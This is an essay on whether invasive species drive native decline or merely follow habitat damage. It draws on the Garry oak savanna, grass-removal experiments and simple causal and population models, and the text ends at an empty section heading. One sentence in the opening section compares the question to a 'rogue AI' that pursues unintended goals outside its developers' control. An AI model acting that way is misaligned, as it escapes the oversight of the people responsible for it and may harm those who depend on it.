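# Invasive species as drivers or passengers of native decline

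## Why invasive species and native decline are found together

An invasive species is one that people have moved outside its natural range and that has then spread and become abundant. IPBES's *Thematic Assessment Report on Invasive Alien Species and Their Control* (2023) lists invasive species among the five most important direct causes of biodiversity loss, along with changes in land and sea use, climate change, pollution and the exploitation of wild organisms.

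Much of the evidence that invasive species cause native decline is that natives are often scarce where invaders are abundant. But people have usually ploughed, grazed, dammed or cleared those places. The invader may have pushed the natives out, or it may have moved in after people had already made the habitat unsuitable for them, and had little further effect. Ecologists call an invader that causes native decline a driver, and one that only benefits from habitat change a passenger. A back-seat driver needs the habitat change to become abundant, and then makes the decline worse.

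The same question applies to a rogue AI, an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and acts outside their control. It might be the main cause of the harm that follows, or it might depend on weaknesses people had already left in software, infrastructure and institutions.

### The terms

A species is native to a place if it lives there without people having brought it. An alien (non-native) species is one that people have moved outside its natural range, on purpose or by accident. If it then maintains a wild population without further help, botanists call it naturalised. Most alien species do not become invasive. IPBES counts more than 37,000 alien species worldwide and classes just over 3,500 of them as invasive.

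Definitions of "invasive" differ. In *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science*, Soto, Balzani, Carneiro and colleagues (2024) proposed using the word for established alien species that are spreading rapidly or have recently done so, and judging their impact separately. In *Invasive Species*, the Garry Oak Ecosystems Recovery Team (GOERT), a conservation group in British Columbia, calls an alien species invasive when it spreads aggressively and also affects native species. The spread-based definition is safer for studying causes, because including harm in the definition partly settles whether invasive species harm native ones before anyone examines the evidence.

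Disturbance is an event or practice that removes or disrupts living cover, such as ploughing, mowing, grazing or fire. Habitat degradation is a lasting change that makes a place less suitable for its native species. The two often occur together, but some native communities need regular disturbance, and stopping it degrades their habitat.

"Decline" also covers losses of very different sizes, from a species disappearing from one river or island (local loss) to its disappearing from the earth (global extinction). Several populations of native freshwater mussels in the St Lawrence River survived decades of environmental damage, then died out within a few years of the arrival of the zebra mussel, an alien species that attaches itself to their shells. But Ricciardi (2004) pointed out in *Assessing species invasions as a cause of extinction* that nobody had yet attributed a global extinction to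 zebra mussels. A species typically has hundreds of genetically distinct populations, so it can lose many of them without going extinct. Evidence that invaders cause local losses therefore does not settle whether they cause extinctions, and invaders may cause many local losses even if they cause few extinctions.

### The Garry oak meadows

Garry oak is a broadleaved tree that grows from Vancouver Island to south-central California. It is surrounded by open meadows of grasses and spring wildflowers, including camas, whose bulbs were a staple food of the Indigenous peoples of the coast. GOERT's *Why Are They Important?* reports at least 694 plant species, subspecies and varieties in these ecosystems, more than in any other land ecosystem in coastal British Columbia. Many of the species are at the northern edge of their range there, so a plant that disappears from Vancouver Island may be lost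 to Canada but still grow in Oregon. The meadows are therefore much better suited to studying local loss than global extinction.

Climate alone does not explain why much of this open country exists. Pollen from the sea bed near Victoria shows that oak savanna reached its greatest extent about 7,500 years ago, when the region was 2 to 4°C warmer than now. The climate became cooler and wetter about 3,800 years ago, which favoured closed forest, but the savanna persisted. Pellatt and Gedalof (2014), in *Environmental change in Garry oak (Quercus garryana) ecosystems*, combined pollen, charcoal and tree-ring records and concluded that Indigenous burning kept many of the meadows open. People lit the fires in late summer and autumn, largely to increase the yield of camas, berries and other foods. Some researchers attribute more of the burning to lightning, at least in Oregon's Willamette Valley.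 But on southeastern Vancouver Island, fires became more frequent during the last 2,000 years while the climate stayed cool and moist, which is hard to explain unless people were setting them.

The burning stopped in stages. European diseases devastated the Indigenous population, settlers displaced many of the survivors, and in 1874 British Columbia's Bush Fire Act restricted burning. Tree rings record the change in a 0.9-hectare plot at Rocky Point, on the southern tip of Vancouver Island, which was almost treeless when Europeans arrived. Oaks established there from about 1850, with a peak in the 1880s, followed by Douglas-fir and other conifers. No oak has grown into the canopy since about 1950, and in the densest parts of the plot the mature oaks are dying. Douglas-fir is a native tree, so this part of the decline does not involve alien species.

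Settlers meanwhile took the best land. GOERT's *What Remains of Garry Oak Ecosystems?* maps 10,443 hectares of these ecosystems around Victoria and the Saanich Peninsula in 1800 and 512 hectares in 1997. On Vancouver Island, 1.5% of the original deep-soil sites remain, compared with 44% of the shallow-soil sites, because rocky ground is hard to farm or build on. *Environmentally biased fragmentation of oak savanna habitat on southeastern Vancouver Island, Canada* shows that oak savanna once covered large areas of flat, low-lying land but now survives mostly on steep, rocky hilltops. The meadows that can be studied today are therefore not representative of the original ones.

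Estimates of the total loss vary with what is counted. *Defining Conservation Strategies with Historical Perspectives* (MacDougall, Beckwith and Maslovat, 2004) compared early survey records with present-day occurrences and estimated a loss of more than 95%. *Herbivory more limiting than competition on early and established native plants* (Gonzales and Arcese, 2008) gives about 80%. GOERT's regional maps together show roughly 11% of the 1800 area remaining, but less than 5% is still in near-natural condition, since mapped remnants can have very little of their original plant life left.

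The alien plants arrived with the same settlers. Gardeners introduced Scotch broom, a yellow-flowered shrub, as an ornamental in 1850. Farmers and land managers sowed perennial grasses for forage and to hold the soil, and other grasses came by accident. In *Are invasive species the drivers of ecological change?*, Didham and colleagues (2005) report 144 naturalised alien plant species. These are 32% of the regional flora, but aliens make up 55 to 75% of the species at any one place and 80 to 90% of the biomass (the total weight of plant matter). In *Invasive perennial grasses in Quercus garryana meadows of southwestern British Columbia*, MacDougall (2002) reports a survey of a site near Duncan where 39 of the 80 plant species were alien, and just two of them, Kentucky bluegrass and orchard grass, averaged 80% of the cover.

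The alien share of species has probably grown over time, though the evidence is limited. A 1972 survey found that 25% of the species in the core of the range were aliens. A 1995 survey found 40 to 76%, but it covered different sites and counted only the herbaceous plants of camas meadows.

### Why looking at a meadow does not settle the matter

In these remnants, alien grasses grow where camas used to grow. The grasses take light, water and nutrients, and Gonzales and Arcese note that both the living plants and their dead litter keep native seeds from establishing. The grasses could therefore have displaced the camas, but their presence alone doesn't show how much of the decline they caused.

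Invasive species and native decline can occur together because a third factor causes both, a problem statisticians call confounding. Suppose a farmer ploughs a camas meadow in 1880 and sows orchard grass for cattle. Ploughing destroys the camas bulbs, and sowing introduces the alien grass. Across a hundred such farms, orchard grass would grow almost exactly where camas had disappeared, even if the grass had no effect on camas. Unploughed land has a similar problem. Invading grasses spread from farms and towns, so the remnants closest to development receive the most alien seed. According to GOERT's *Why Are They Disappearing?*, these remnants also suffer most from overuse and pollution.

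Native decline can also lead to invasion. IPBES reports that diverse native communities tend to resist invasion because their species already occupy the space a newcomer would need, and that communities that have lost species resist less well.

Factors other than ploughing and invasive grasses can also hold back native plants. Gonzales and Arcese found that grazing animals limited native plants more than competition did in an invaded meadow. The tree-ring studies show how hard it is to separate such causes by observation alone. Since about 1950, young oaks have reached the canopy only on some small islands, where large herbivores are presumably absent. Those islands also tend to have few invasive species and thin, rocky soils, so the lack of browsing, the scarcity of invaders or the soil could each explain the pattern.

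Dates do little to separate the possible causes, because several changes happened at about the same time. Within a few decades of the mid-nineteenth century, Scotch broom and the first wave of farms arrived, the Indigenous population collapsed, regular burning ended, and so did the Little Ice Age, a cool period of several centuries. There is also no good record of what the meadows looked like before. MacDougall, Beckwith and Maslovat found 23 documents from 1790 to 1951 that describe the meadows, but these give the general structure of the vegetation and little detail on which native plants grew where. GOERT concedes that both the old balance between grasses and wildflowers and the extent to which alien grasses have changed it are largely unknown.

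Didham and colleagues conclude that observation alone cannot show which process produced a landscape like this one, since a driver and a passenger would both leave a meadow full of alien grass. Removing the grass would have different effects in the two cases, and MacDougall and Turkington removed it in their study, *Are invasive species the drivers or passengers of change in degraded ecosystems?* (2005).

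### How the question became a dispute

Ecologists had known for years that many invaders take advantage of disturbed ground. Didham and colleagues note that every major review of the preceding decade had mentioned it. Ecologists were nonetheless alarmed about invasions. As late as 1996, the ecologist Peter Vitousek and his colleagues complained that even the people working to control invasions were not taking them seriously enough. Over the following years, invasion rose to near the top of most lists of threats.

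In September 2004, Gurevitch and Padilla's *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?* argued that much of the evidence linking invaders to extinctions was anecdotal or speculative, and called for a more critical look at the data. Ricciardi replied in December. He accepted that a common factor such as habitat alteration might promote both invasion and extinction, but thought that their main example, the decline of North American freshwater mussels, was a bad one because several separate lines of evidence implicated the zebra mussel. In 2005, Clavero and García-Berthou's *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions* used the same extinction database as Gurevitch and Padilla and reached the opposite conclusion. The meadow experiment, also published that year, made "driver" and "passenger" the terms of the argument. Didham and colleagues valued the experiment more for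 showing that the question was testable than for its results on two grasses. They complained that researchers kept treating habitat loss and invasion as separate problems, each with its own literature, when the two plainly interact.

Whether invasive species are drivers or passengers affects how restoration money should be spent. Shackelford and colleagues describe a common way of restoring damaged urban sites, which is to control the invasive species and leave the rest of the ecosystem to recover by itself. This makes sense if the invaders are drivers. But if they are passengers, crews can remove invasive grass for years and see few natives recover, because fires are still absent and no native seed is arriving. The money would then be better spent on controlled burning, sowing native seed or protecting the remaining deep-soil land from development. However, MacDougall, Beckwith and Maslovat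 warn that bringing back fire could harm rare plants on sites that now shelter many species at risk.

Treating a driver as a passenger can be as harmful as the reverse. In the experiments Ricciardi cites, native mussels survived better after researchers removed the zebra mussels from their shells. Cleaning up the water in the St Lawrence without removing the zebra mussels would probably not have saved the native populations.

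## Three causal models: driver, passenger and back-seat driver

In a degraded, invaded meadow, the damage people have done to the habitat, the invader, and the native species might affect one another. The models differ over which affects which. Ecologists draw each model as a diagram in which an arrow from one factor to another means that changing the first would change the second, and a missing arrow means that it would not.

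### Driver and passenger

In MacDougall and Turkington's driver model, the invader causes the natives to decline. They were writing about plants, so the invader does this by competing with the natives, but the model would also fit a predator or a parasite. People may have damaged the habitat as well, but the damage isn't what keeps the natives scarce. Removing the invader should therefore bring them back. Repairing the habitat while leaving the invader in place should do little, and doing both should achieve about as much as removal alone.

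In the passenger model, habitat damage causes the natives to decline and lets the invader, which tolerates the new conditions better, fill the space. The invader itself does not affect the natives, so removing it should not help them. Repairing the habitat should bring them back equally well whether or not anyone removes the invader.

How to restore native plants depends on what limits them. MacDougall and Turkington had in mind both environmental change, such as the loss of regular fires, and dispersal limitation, where a species is missing from places it could grow because its seeds don't get there. In his thesis on the same savanna, *Joint effects of competition, recruitment limitation, and fire suppression*, MacDougall suggested that breaking a landscape into fragments might limit native plants more than competition from invaders does. If so, bringing back fire would not be enough without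 also sowing native seed.

Dispersal limitation also makes removal harder to interpret. Suppose an invasive grass has excluded a wildflower whose nearest surviving population is ten kilometres away. Removing the grass would not bring the wildflower back, so the grass would wrongly look like a passenger. Researchers can avoid this problem by sowing native seed in both cleared and uncleared plots. Competition is probably keeping the species out if the seedlings survive only in the cleared plots, but probably not if they survive equally well in both.

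MacDougall and Turkington also tested the driver model by looking at which species responded to removal. Plants that gather light and nutrients in similar ways should compete most strongly, so if competition for resources explains the decline, removing an invasive grass should help native grasses more than wildflowers or shrubs.

### When both causes act

Didham and colleagues argued in 2005 that the driver and passenger models are extreme cases of a more general one, in which habitat damage and invasion both harm the natives. Their diagram has an arrow from each cause to the natives. It can also have an arrow from the damage to the invader, and one back if, for example, an invasive plant makes fires more frequent.

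This interacting-causes model predicts that native species will partly recover after the invader is removed. Species that the invader was holding back should increase, but those held back by habitat damage should not. Repairing the habitat should also produce a partial recovery, and doing both should produce the largest recovery. The model is probably closer to the truth in most places than the pure driver or passenger model, but it is much harder to refute because almost any partial recovery is consistent with it. It becomes useful only once someone measures the strength of each causal effect.

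In 2012 the ecologist Jonathan Bauer described a more specific combination, the back-seat driver. Its diagram is the passenger diagram with one added arrow from the invader to the natives.

Removing a back-seat driver should reverse the losses it added, but not those the habitat damage caused directly. The invader is also likely to return, because the conditions that favoured it remain. Repairing the habitat before the invader arrives should prevent both sets of losses. Repairing it afterwards is less certain to work, because an invader that can persist without the damage once established will also need removing. One that still depends on the damage should dwindle as the habitat recovers. Combining removal with repair is the safest option in either case.

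Bauer, Rutherford and colleagues (2013) described one way an invader could need damage to get in and then cause harm of its own. Their example was *Euonymus fortunei*, an evergreen vine that has invaded forests in the eastern United States. Native seedlings that they planted among the vines established well, but very few natives grew there from seed. The vine may therefore be unable to displace established plants, and need something else to thin them out first. Once it has covered the ground, it stops the next generation from replacing them.

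Bauer's definition of back-seat drivers covers both invaders that need disturbance and those that merely benefit from it. Including the second group makes the definition too broad. A great many invaders do better on disturbed ground, including some that would do serious harm without it, so most drivers would count as back-seat drivers. Limiting the term to invaders that need disturbance gives a testable prediction that intact habitat should be safe from them.

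### An example with 20 native species

Suppose researchers divide a meadow with 20 native species into plots. They leave some plots alone, disturb some, introduce the invader to some, and do both to the rest. After several years, the untouched plots and the plots with only the invader have lost no native species, the plots with only disturbance have lost 4, and the plots with both have lost 10.

If the two causes acted separately, the plots with both should have lost 4 + 0 = 4 species. They lost 10, so 6 of the losses occurred only because the two causes were present together. Statisticians call this excess the interaction:

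interaction = both − disturbance alone − invader alone + neither = 10 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 6

The invader is a back-seat driver because it causes losses only on disturbed ground, where its presence raises them from 4 to 10. A passenger would cause no losses on either kind of ground, and a driver that acts without help would also cause them on undisturbed ground.

Other models could produce the same 10 losses in the plots with both. The table shows the number of native species lost under each.

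| Model | Neither | Disturbance alone | Invader alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Passenger | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Two causes that simply add up | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Back-seat driver | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Landscapes that are both damaged and invaded, like the Garry oak meadows, correspond to the "both" column, where every model gives the same number.

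Removing the invader moves a plot from "both" to "disturbance alone". If the lost species can return, removing a driver brings back all 10 species and removing a passenger brings back none. In each of the last two rows, removal brings back 6. A removal experiment can therefore show that an invader adds to the losses, but not whether it needed the disturbance to do so.

Repairing the habitat but leaving the invader moves the plot to "invader alone". This brings back 4 species if the causes add up and all 10 if the invader is a back-seat driver, so repair separates the two models that removal could not. But all 10 also return if the invader is a passenger, so someone who tried only repair might conclude that the invader had never mattered, even if it had kept out 6 species while the habitat was damaged. Distinguishing all four models requires both treatments.

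People often call an invader a passenger because it grows only where the land has been disturbed. That observation supports an arrow from disturbance to the invader, which the passenger and back-seat driver models share, but it doesn't show whether there is also an arrow from the invader to the natives. The invader in the example depends completely on the disturbance but still adds 6 losses, whereas a true passenger would add none.

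Treating the models as points on a single scale can cause the same confusion. *California annual grass invaders* (HilleRisLambers, Yelenik and colleagues, 2010) describes driver and passenger as opposite ends of a continuum, and *Invasive Impatiens glandulifera*, a study of an invasive balsam, places back-seat drivers between them. *Disentangling the impacts of exotic plants and habitat disturbance* (Golemiec, 2020) adds "partial driver" and "partial passenger" models. A single scale works well enough for how much harm an invader adds, but it doesn't also show how much the invader needs habitat damage, and an invader can score high on both. An invader's position on the scale also doesn't determine how much of the loss of the 6 species to attribute to each cause, since they disappeared only where both causes were present.

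Disturbance can increase or reduce the harm an invader does to native species. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* reports simulations in which the researchers raised the death rate of every species, as extra trampling, mowing or fire might. This generally increased the number of extinctions that invaders caused. But it limited the impact of invaders that compete strongly and colonise poorly, because disturbance keeps clearing ground that these species are slow to reoccupy. Protecting a site from disturbance could therefore make their invasion more harmful.

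### More invaders, or more harm from each

The invader in the example did no harm on undisturbed ground, but the species count doesn't show why. It may have hardly grown there, or it may have grown well but the natives could withstand it until disturbance weakened them.

In *Interactive effects of habitat modification and species invasion on native species decline* (2007), Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues distinguished two ways that habitat damage can increase the harm invaders do to natives. In the numerically mediated pathway, damage increases the number of invaders, but each invader does as much harm as before. In the functionally moderated pathway, damage increases the per-capita effect, which is the harm each invader does. In a diagram, the first is a chain of arrows from damage to invader to natives. The second needs an arrow from damage to the arrow between invader and natives, because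 damage changes how strongly the invader affects natives.

Suppose 10 alien predatory fish in a stretch of river each eat 5 native fish a week, or 50 in total. A new dam creates still water where the aliens breed well, and their number rises to 40. They now eat 200 native fish a week, though each still eats 5. In another river that also starts with 10 aliens, engineers remove the plants where native fish hide. The number of aliens stays the same, but prey is now easy to catch, so each eats 20 a week and the total is again 200. *Invasive species and habitat degradation in Iberian streams* (Hermoso, Clavero and colleagues, 2011) gives this kind of damage as an example of the per-capita pathway.

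The two rivers need different treatment. In the first, culling the aliens back to 10 would reduce the toll to 50 even with the dam in place. The second has no extra aliens to cull, so managers would have to cut the alien population to two or three fish to get the same result. Replanting the cover would achieve it without removing any fish.

An experiment in Hawaii, cited by Didham and colleagues, may be an example of the second kind. An invasive gecko outcompeted a native one for insects, but only where human disturbance had caused the insects to clump together. If the insects were spread out again, the invasive gecko should do much less harm at the same density.

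How an experiment controls invader numbers therefore affects what it can detect. If researchers keep invaders at the same density on disturbed and undisturbed plots, they can detect whether disturbance changes the invaders' per-capita effect, but not whether it changes their numbers. If researchers introduce a few invaders and let them multiply, the result combines both pathways, and they have to count the invaders as well as the natives to separate the two.

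The harm from each additional invader can depend on how many are already there, so Strayer recommends plotting total impact against abundance. The first few mussels on a rock might do little, and the next few might smother everything. If damaged sites have more invaders and also more harm per invader, crowding might explain the greater harm. Showing that the damage itself increased the harm per invader requires comparing damaged and undamaged sites with similar invader densities.

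### Invaders that damage the habitat themselves

People caused the habitat damage described so far, but some invaders cause it themselves. Cheatgrass, a European grass that has spread across western North America, builds up fine, flammable litter that makes fires more frequent, and it recovers from them faster than native shrubs do. Goldfish and carp stir up mud as they feed, which reduces rooted plants and hides the fish from predators that hunt by sight. Ecologists call this kind of habitat change ecosystem engineering.

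*When does ecosystem engineering cause invasion and species replacement?* (Gonzalez, Lambert and Ricciardi, 2008) models a resident species and an invader that never fight, eat each other or compete for food. The two species need different habitats, and the invader can turn the resident's habitat into its own.

The variables are the abundance of the resident (R) and of the invader (I), and the amounts of native habitat (H₁), converted habitat (H₂) and degraded habitat (D), which neither species can use. The total amount of habitat, T, stays fixed. Each invader converts each unit of native habitat at a rate b. Converted habitat breaks down into degraded habitat at a rate δ, and degraded habitat regenerates into native habitat at a rate ρ. One unit of habitat supports one individual, and each species grows at its own rate (r₁ or r₂) until its habitat is full:

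dR/dt = r₁R(1 − R/H₁)

dI/dt = r₂I(1 − I/H₂)

dH₁/dt = ρD − bIH₁

dH₂/dt = bIH₁ − δH₂

When the invader first arrives, nearly all the habitat is native, so each invader converts about bT units per unit of time. A converted unit lasts 1/δ on average. The invader can spread if each unit of converted habitat leads to more than one new unit before it breaks down, which requires bT/δ > 1, or b > δ/T. If it spreads, the native habitat settles at δ/b and the converted habitat at (T − δ/b)/(1 + δ/ρ). Each population settles at the same value as its habitat.

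With T = 10 and δ and ρ both equal to 2, the invader survives only if b is above 0.2, so at b = 0.1 it dies out. At b = 0.5 it coexists with the resident, with 4 units of native habitat, 3 converted and 3 degraded. Native habitat falls to 1 unit at b = 2 and to 0.1 at b = 20, where the resident has almost gone. Gonzalez and colleagues found the same sequence of failure, coexistence, dominance and exclusion as they raised the conversion rate in their simulations.

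In this model, people have only introduced the invader. Yet at b = 0.5, a surveyor would find that natives had declined by 60%, the invader was common, and nearly a third of the habitat was degraded. The site would look like good evidence for the passenger model, though the invader had caused all of the damage. Degraded habitat next to an invader counts against the driver model only if the degradation came first.

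The equations also imply that restoring degraded habitat faster doesn't increase the amount of native habitat that remains, because that amount, δ/b, doesn't depend on the regeneration rate ρ. If a restoration programme raises ρ from 2 to 8 while b stays at 0.5, the native habitat remains at 4 units and the invader's habitat grows from 3 to 4.8, because the invader converts the restored ground. Raising δ, the rate at which converted habitat breaks down, does increase native habitat, and once δ reaches 5 the invader can no longer persist. Removing the invader also works, since the converted habitat then breaks down and eventually all of it regenerates.

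Gonzalez and colleagues also considered invaders that help one another convert habitat. Zebra mussels, for example, can't easily settle on soft mud but can settle on one another's shells, so each cluster makes room for more. In this version, each invader converts habitat at a rate cI, which rises with the number of invaders, and the total rate per unit of native habitat is cI². The invader can persist only if cT² is greater than 4δ(1 + δ/ρ). Just above that threshold, a successful invasion halves the resident's population at once, instead of reducing it gradually as b rises.

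Even above the threshold, a small introduction can fail. In one set of simulations, an invader with a starting abundance of 1 died out, one starting at 2 took over after a long delay, and one starting at 4 took over quickly. But when half the habitat had already been converted, an invader starting at just 0.01 could take over. Failed introductions can therefore help later ones succeed, if the habitat they converted lasts long enough. The same species could be a driver when it arrives in large numbers and a back-seat driver when it arrives in small ones, because a small population needs habitat that something else has already changed.

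The model shows that an invader could produce the degradation found around it, but not how often this happens. Gonzalez and colleagues said that nobody yet knew how often invaders need ecosystem engineering to establish, and that there were few measurements of how fast converted habitat breaks down. *Ecosystem disturbance as a niche construction strategy* (2026) suggests that ecologists have too often treated the disturbance an invader causes as a side effect, when it may help the invasion succeed.

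The results of a removal experiment also depend on how long the invader's changes last. Gonzalez and colleagues cite experiments in which the water was 40 to 60% less cloudy a year after introduced carp were removed, and native plants could grow again in places from which they had been excluded. The effects of the Mediterranean ice plant last longer. It builds up salt in its tissues and releases it into the soil when it dies, and the salt continues to suppress native plants for at least two years after the ice plant has gone. A one-year removal trial might therefore show no recovery and lead researchers to class the ice plant as a passenger, even though its salt was still suppressing the native plants.

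## Removing two invasive grasses from a Canadian oak savanna

MacDougall and Turkington ran their removal experiment in the Cowichan Garry Oak Preserve near Duncan, on Vancouver Island, which had not burned for more than 150 years. Two alien grasses, Kentucky bluegrass (*Poa pratensis*) and orchard grass (*Dactylis glomerata*), made up roughly 50 to 80% of the plant cover. If competition from these grasses was keeping native plants scarce, the natives should have recovered once the grasses were removed.

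### The treatments

MacDougall and Turkington ran the experiment at one site with deep soil and one with shallow soil. They mowed some plots, which removed the leaves and stems but left the roots. In others, they weeded out the two grasses by hand, roots included. They left other plots untouched as controls and followed all the plots for three years.

MacDougall and Turkington (2007), in *Does the type of disturbance matter when restoring disturbance-dependent grasslands?*, describe what appears to be the same trial, with burning as a third treatment and a fourth year of results. The soil was 43 cm deep at one site and 8 cm at the other. At each site, they randomly assigned the treatments to one-square-metre plots within ten blocks of 4 by 10 metres. In May 2000, before any treatment, they recorded the cover of each species, the flowering heads of the common ones, and the available light,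 moisture and nitrogen. They then treated the plots every year, some in July and some in early October.

The summer treatments nearly eliminated the grasses, and after four years each covered less than 2.5% of the treated plots. In the control plots, on deep soil, bluegrass covered about 50% of the ground and orchard grass 16%. On shallow soil, each covered about a quarter. Autumn mowing and burning worked less well. Bluegrass fell from 65% to 10% on deep soil and from 25% to 11% on shallow soil, but orchard grass did not decline significantly. In a conference abstract on the trial, MacDougall and Turkington attribute the difference to the July sun, which killed grasses that the treatment had already damaged. In the summer plots, at least, failure to remove the grasses can't explain a weak recovery of native plants.

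### What grew after the grasses had gone

According to Didham and colleagues, total plant production fell quickly and stayed low, so the remaining plants did not make up for the lost grass. Perennial forbs (broadleaved plants without woody stems, including most of the wildflowers) gradually replaced perennial grasses as the dominant plants. Most of this growth came from native forbs that were already in the plots when the trial began. Very few new perennials, native or alien, established themselves within three years.

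Of the 79 species in the plots, 36 either did not respond or declined without the grass. The 79 include aliens, which made up about half the species in MacDougall's earlier survey of the site, so this count does not show that nearly half the natives failed to recover. The species that increased also included aliens, because the two grasses had been suppressing other introduced plants as well as natives. According to the conference abstract, alien species that had been rare spread on shallow soil after mowing or burning.

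Whether the natives recovered depends partly on the measure. Didham and colleagues found that the proportion of native species in deep-soil plots did not change significantly after summer weeding, and concluded that native dominance had not returned. But MacDougall reported in his thesis that removal greatly increased the cover of native forbs. Both findings can be true if the natives already present grew larger while hardly any new native species arrived.

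This ambiguity has let people describe the same meadow in opposite ways. In 2004 MacDougall, who had just finished his doctorate at the University of British Columbia, told the university that invasive grasses and other introduced species had "choked out the native plants". A year later he and Turkington favoured the passenger model in their paper. Gonzales and Arcese cite the four-year results as one reason to believe that alien grasses displaced the native forbs.

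MacDougall and Turkington based their conclusion partly on which species responded to the removal. Forbs and woody plants responded most strongly, although competition for resources should have suppressed the native grasses most. They inferred that the long absence of fire did more to determine which species were common than those species' ability to capture light, water or nutrients.

That inference is weaker for the mown and burned plots than for the weeded ones. California brome (*Bromus carinatus*), a native grass with a similar form, responded to the summer treatments much as the two aliens did. Mowing and burning damage native grass too, which could hide any benefit from reduced competition. Forbs might also respond strongly because removing tall grass gives them more light. The treatments increased light at ground level but left soil moisture and nitrogen unchanged. A separate competition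 experiment in MacDougall's thesis showed that bluegrass dominates by shading its neighbours and sending up new shoots in the shade.

### Why so few natives arrived

MacDougall and Turkington sowed native seed in treated and untreated plots to find out whether it was failing to arrive or failing to grow. A few seedlings survived under heavy grass cover, and significantly more survived where the grass was gone. In his thesis, MacDougall reports that most of the native species he added established in the standing grass without burning, although burning improved their survival.

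To see why this points to a lack of seed, suppose that plots without added seed produce almost no seedlings, whether or not they are cleared, while sowing produces 5 surviving seedlings in a grassy plot and 15 in a cleared one. The lack of seed is the first obstacle, because weeding cannot make up for it. Competition also matters, because the grass prevents 10 of the 15 seedlings that could have lived in a sown plot. MacDougall had similarly concluded in 2002 that dispersal was the main limit on new native plants and that the dense grass probably added to it.

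Seed limitation can also explain how alien grasses come to dominate without being better competitors. Their seed keeps arriving from farms and towns, while most of the native plants that once supplied seed disappeared with the savanna. Alien grass may therefore occupy bare ground simply because no native seed arrives. Didham and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results, and suggest that a shortage of native recruits explains alien dominance in degraded places more often than competitive exclusion does. They also call the generality of the passenger model "highly contentious".

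However, a shortage of young native plants does not by itself rule out the invader as the cause of decline. Yurkonis, Meiners and Wacholder (2005) found that invaders reduced the number of species in plant communities largely by preventing new species from colonising, and less by eliminating those already there. Such an invader would leave few young natives, just as isolation from seed sources would.

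At Cowichan, recruits remained scarce even after the grass was gone, so the grass in each plot was probably not the main obstacle. But each plot covered only one square metre of a meadow that was still full of grass. Much of the seed that could reach a plot would come from plants outside it, and MacDougall and Turkington found that competition reduces native plants' reproduction. The grass may therefore have caused part of the seed shortage. Comparing fully cleared meadows with uncleared ones at similar distances from native seed sources would help to show how much.

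### Effects that a passenger would not have

Camas (*Camassia quamash*) benefited directly from removal, producing more flowering heads on shallow soil in plots weeded in summer than in untouched plots. Didham and colleagues caution that this response was not typical of other species or treatments, but some other natives also gained cover or grew more. MacDougall and Turkington wrote that their evidence pointed towards the passenger model "as the underlying cause of exotic dominance", but accepted that the grasses substantially affected the rest of the community. Their conclusion is mainly about why the grasses became dominant, and does not mean that the grasses were harmless afterwards, as a strict passenger would be.

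The comparison with fire also suggests that the grasses do harm. If native plants were scarce because they needed fire for reasons unrelated to the grasses, burning should have helped them more than weeding did. Over four years the treatments were about equally effective, and the season and site mattered more than the method. Much of the benefit of fire may therefore come from removing grass and litter. If so, grass built up after regular burning ended and suppressed the forbs. An unburned native grass might have done the same, so the harm may not depend on the grass being alien.

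The two grasses also have effects that restorers would want to keep. They restrict woody plants, which increased after the grasses were removed. Didham and colleagues say the grasses keep the savanna open by slowing its change into alien woodland, and suggest that native perennial grasses would do this equally well if they could spread as easily. Clearing the grasses without replacing them could therefore lead to an invasion by alien woody plants, which cast deeper shade. The grasses can also shelter native seedlings if they are mown in autumn, which reduces competition but leaves some cover. July treatment kills more grass, so the best season depends on whether the aim is to eliminate the grass or to establish natives within it.

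Later work at the same preserve found a kind of competition that the original trial had not detected. Gedalof, Davy and Berg (2022), in *Exotic Grasses Reduce Infiltration and Moisture Availability in a Temperate Oak Savanna*, compared two plots where herbicide had almost eliminated the alien grasses to two neighbouring plots where aliens covered about 30% and 45% of the ground. Probes recorded soil moisture every four hours from February to October 2007. At 20 cm deep, soil under alien grass was 11.0% drier in one pair of plots and 4.6% drier in the other. At 5 cm, soil under the grass was wetter on average but dried faster after rain, losing 3.4% of its moisture in four days compared with 1.5% in the treated plots.

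MacDougall and Turkington had found no effect on soil moisture, perhaps because they took most of their measurements in May. Gedalof and colleagues found the soil close to saturation until the start of that month. Water becomes scarce later, when many forbs have finished growing but shallow-rooted oak seedlings are still active. The grasses could therefore have little effect on the water supply of spring wildflowers and still help prevent young oaks from surviving.

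The evidence for this is limited. Gedalof and colleagues studied only two pairs of plots in one wetter-than-average season, and they measured water rather than seedling survival. Their statistical test counted eight rain events in each of the two pairs as 16 comparisons, so it does not show that other plots would behave the same way. They also said they could not tell whether competition was the dominant process.

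### What the trial can reveal about the past

Three years is a short time for perennial plants, especially if recovery depends on seed arriving, growing into adults and producing more seed. Strayer, Eviner and colleagues argue that an invader's effects can also strengthen, weaken or change in kind over longer periods, because materials build up in the soil, the mix of species shifts and populations evolve.

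The meadow may also have alternated between grasses and forbs before settlers arrived. In a thesis, MacDougall proposes that fire turned grassland into a community of forbs. Forbs produce much less plant matter than grasses, so litter would have been too sparse to carry another fire until the grasses returned and built up enough fuel. A trial of three or four years could record the shift to forbs but end before the grasses returned.

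More time might not be enough without more seed. In *Ten years of pulling*, Shackelford, Murray and colleagues (2019) resurveyed 30 savanna patches around Victoria after a decade in which some had been weeded far more than others. The amount of weeding explained little of the change. Changes in species composition depended more on how well connected a patch was to other savanna, which fits seed limitation. But the survey can't be treated as a longer version of the Cowichan trial, because volunteers pulled a range of invaders, including shrubs, and the weeding wasn't randomly assigned.

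Even a much longer and larger trial could not show what caused the original decline. Suppose a farmer ploughed up the camas in one meadow a century ago, and alien grass smothered it in another. If no bulbs or seed remain in either, clearing the grass today will have the same result in both.

Didham and colleagues point out that small experiments cannot detect a past cause of decline if the ecosystem has changed irreversibly. For example, an invader might change how often a place burns and push it into a new stable state that persists after the invader has gone. Sowing camas in the two meadows would show whether it could live there today, but not why it disappeared.

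A recovery after removal is therefore easier to interpret than a failure to recover. The extra camas flowers are good evidence that the grass was limiting camas at the time of the experiment, but the lack of new native plants is much weaker evidence that the grass had never displaced any natives.

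## Whether removing invasive plants brings native plants back

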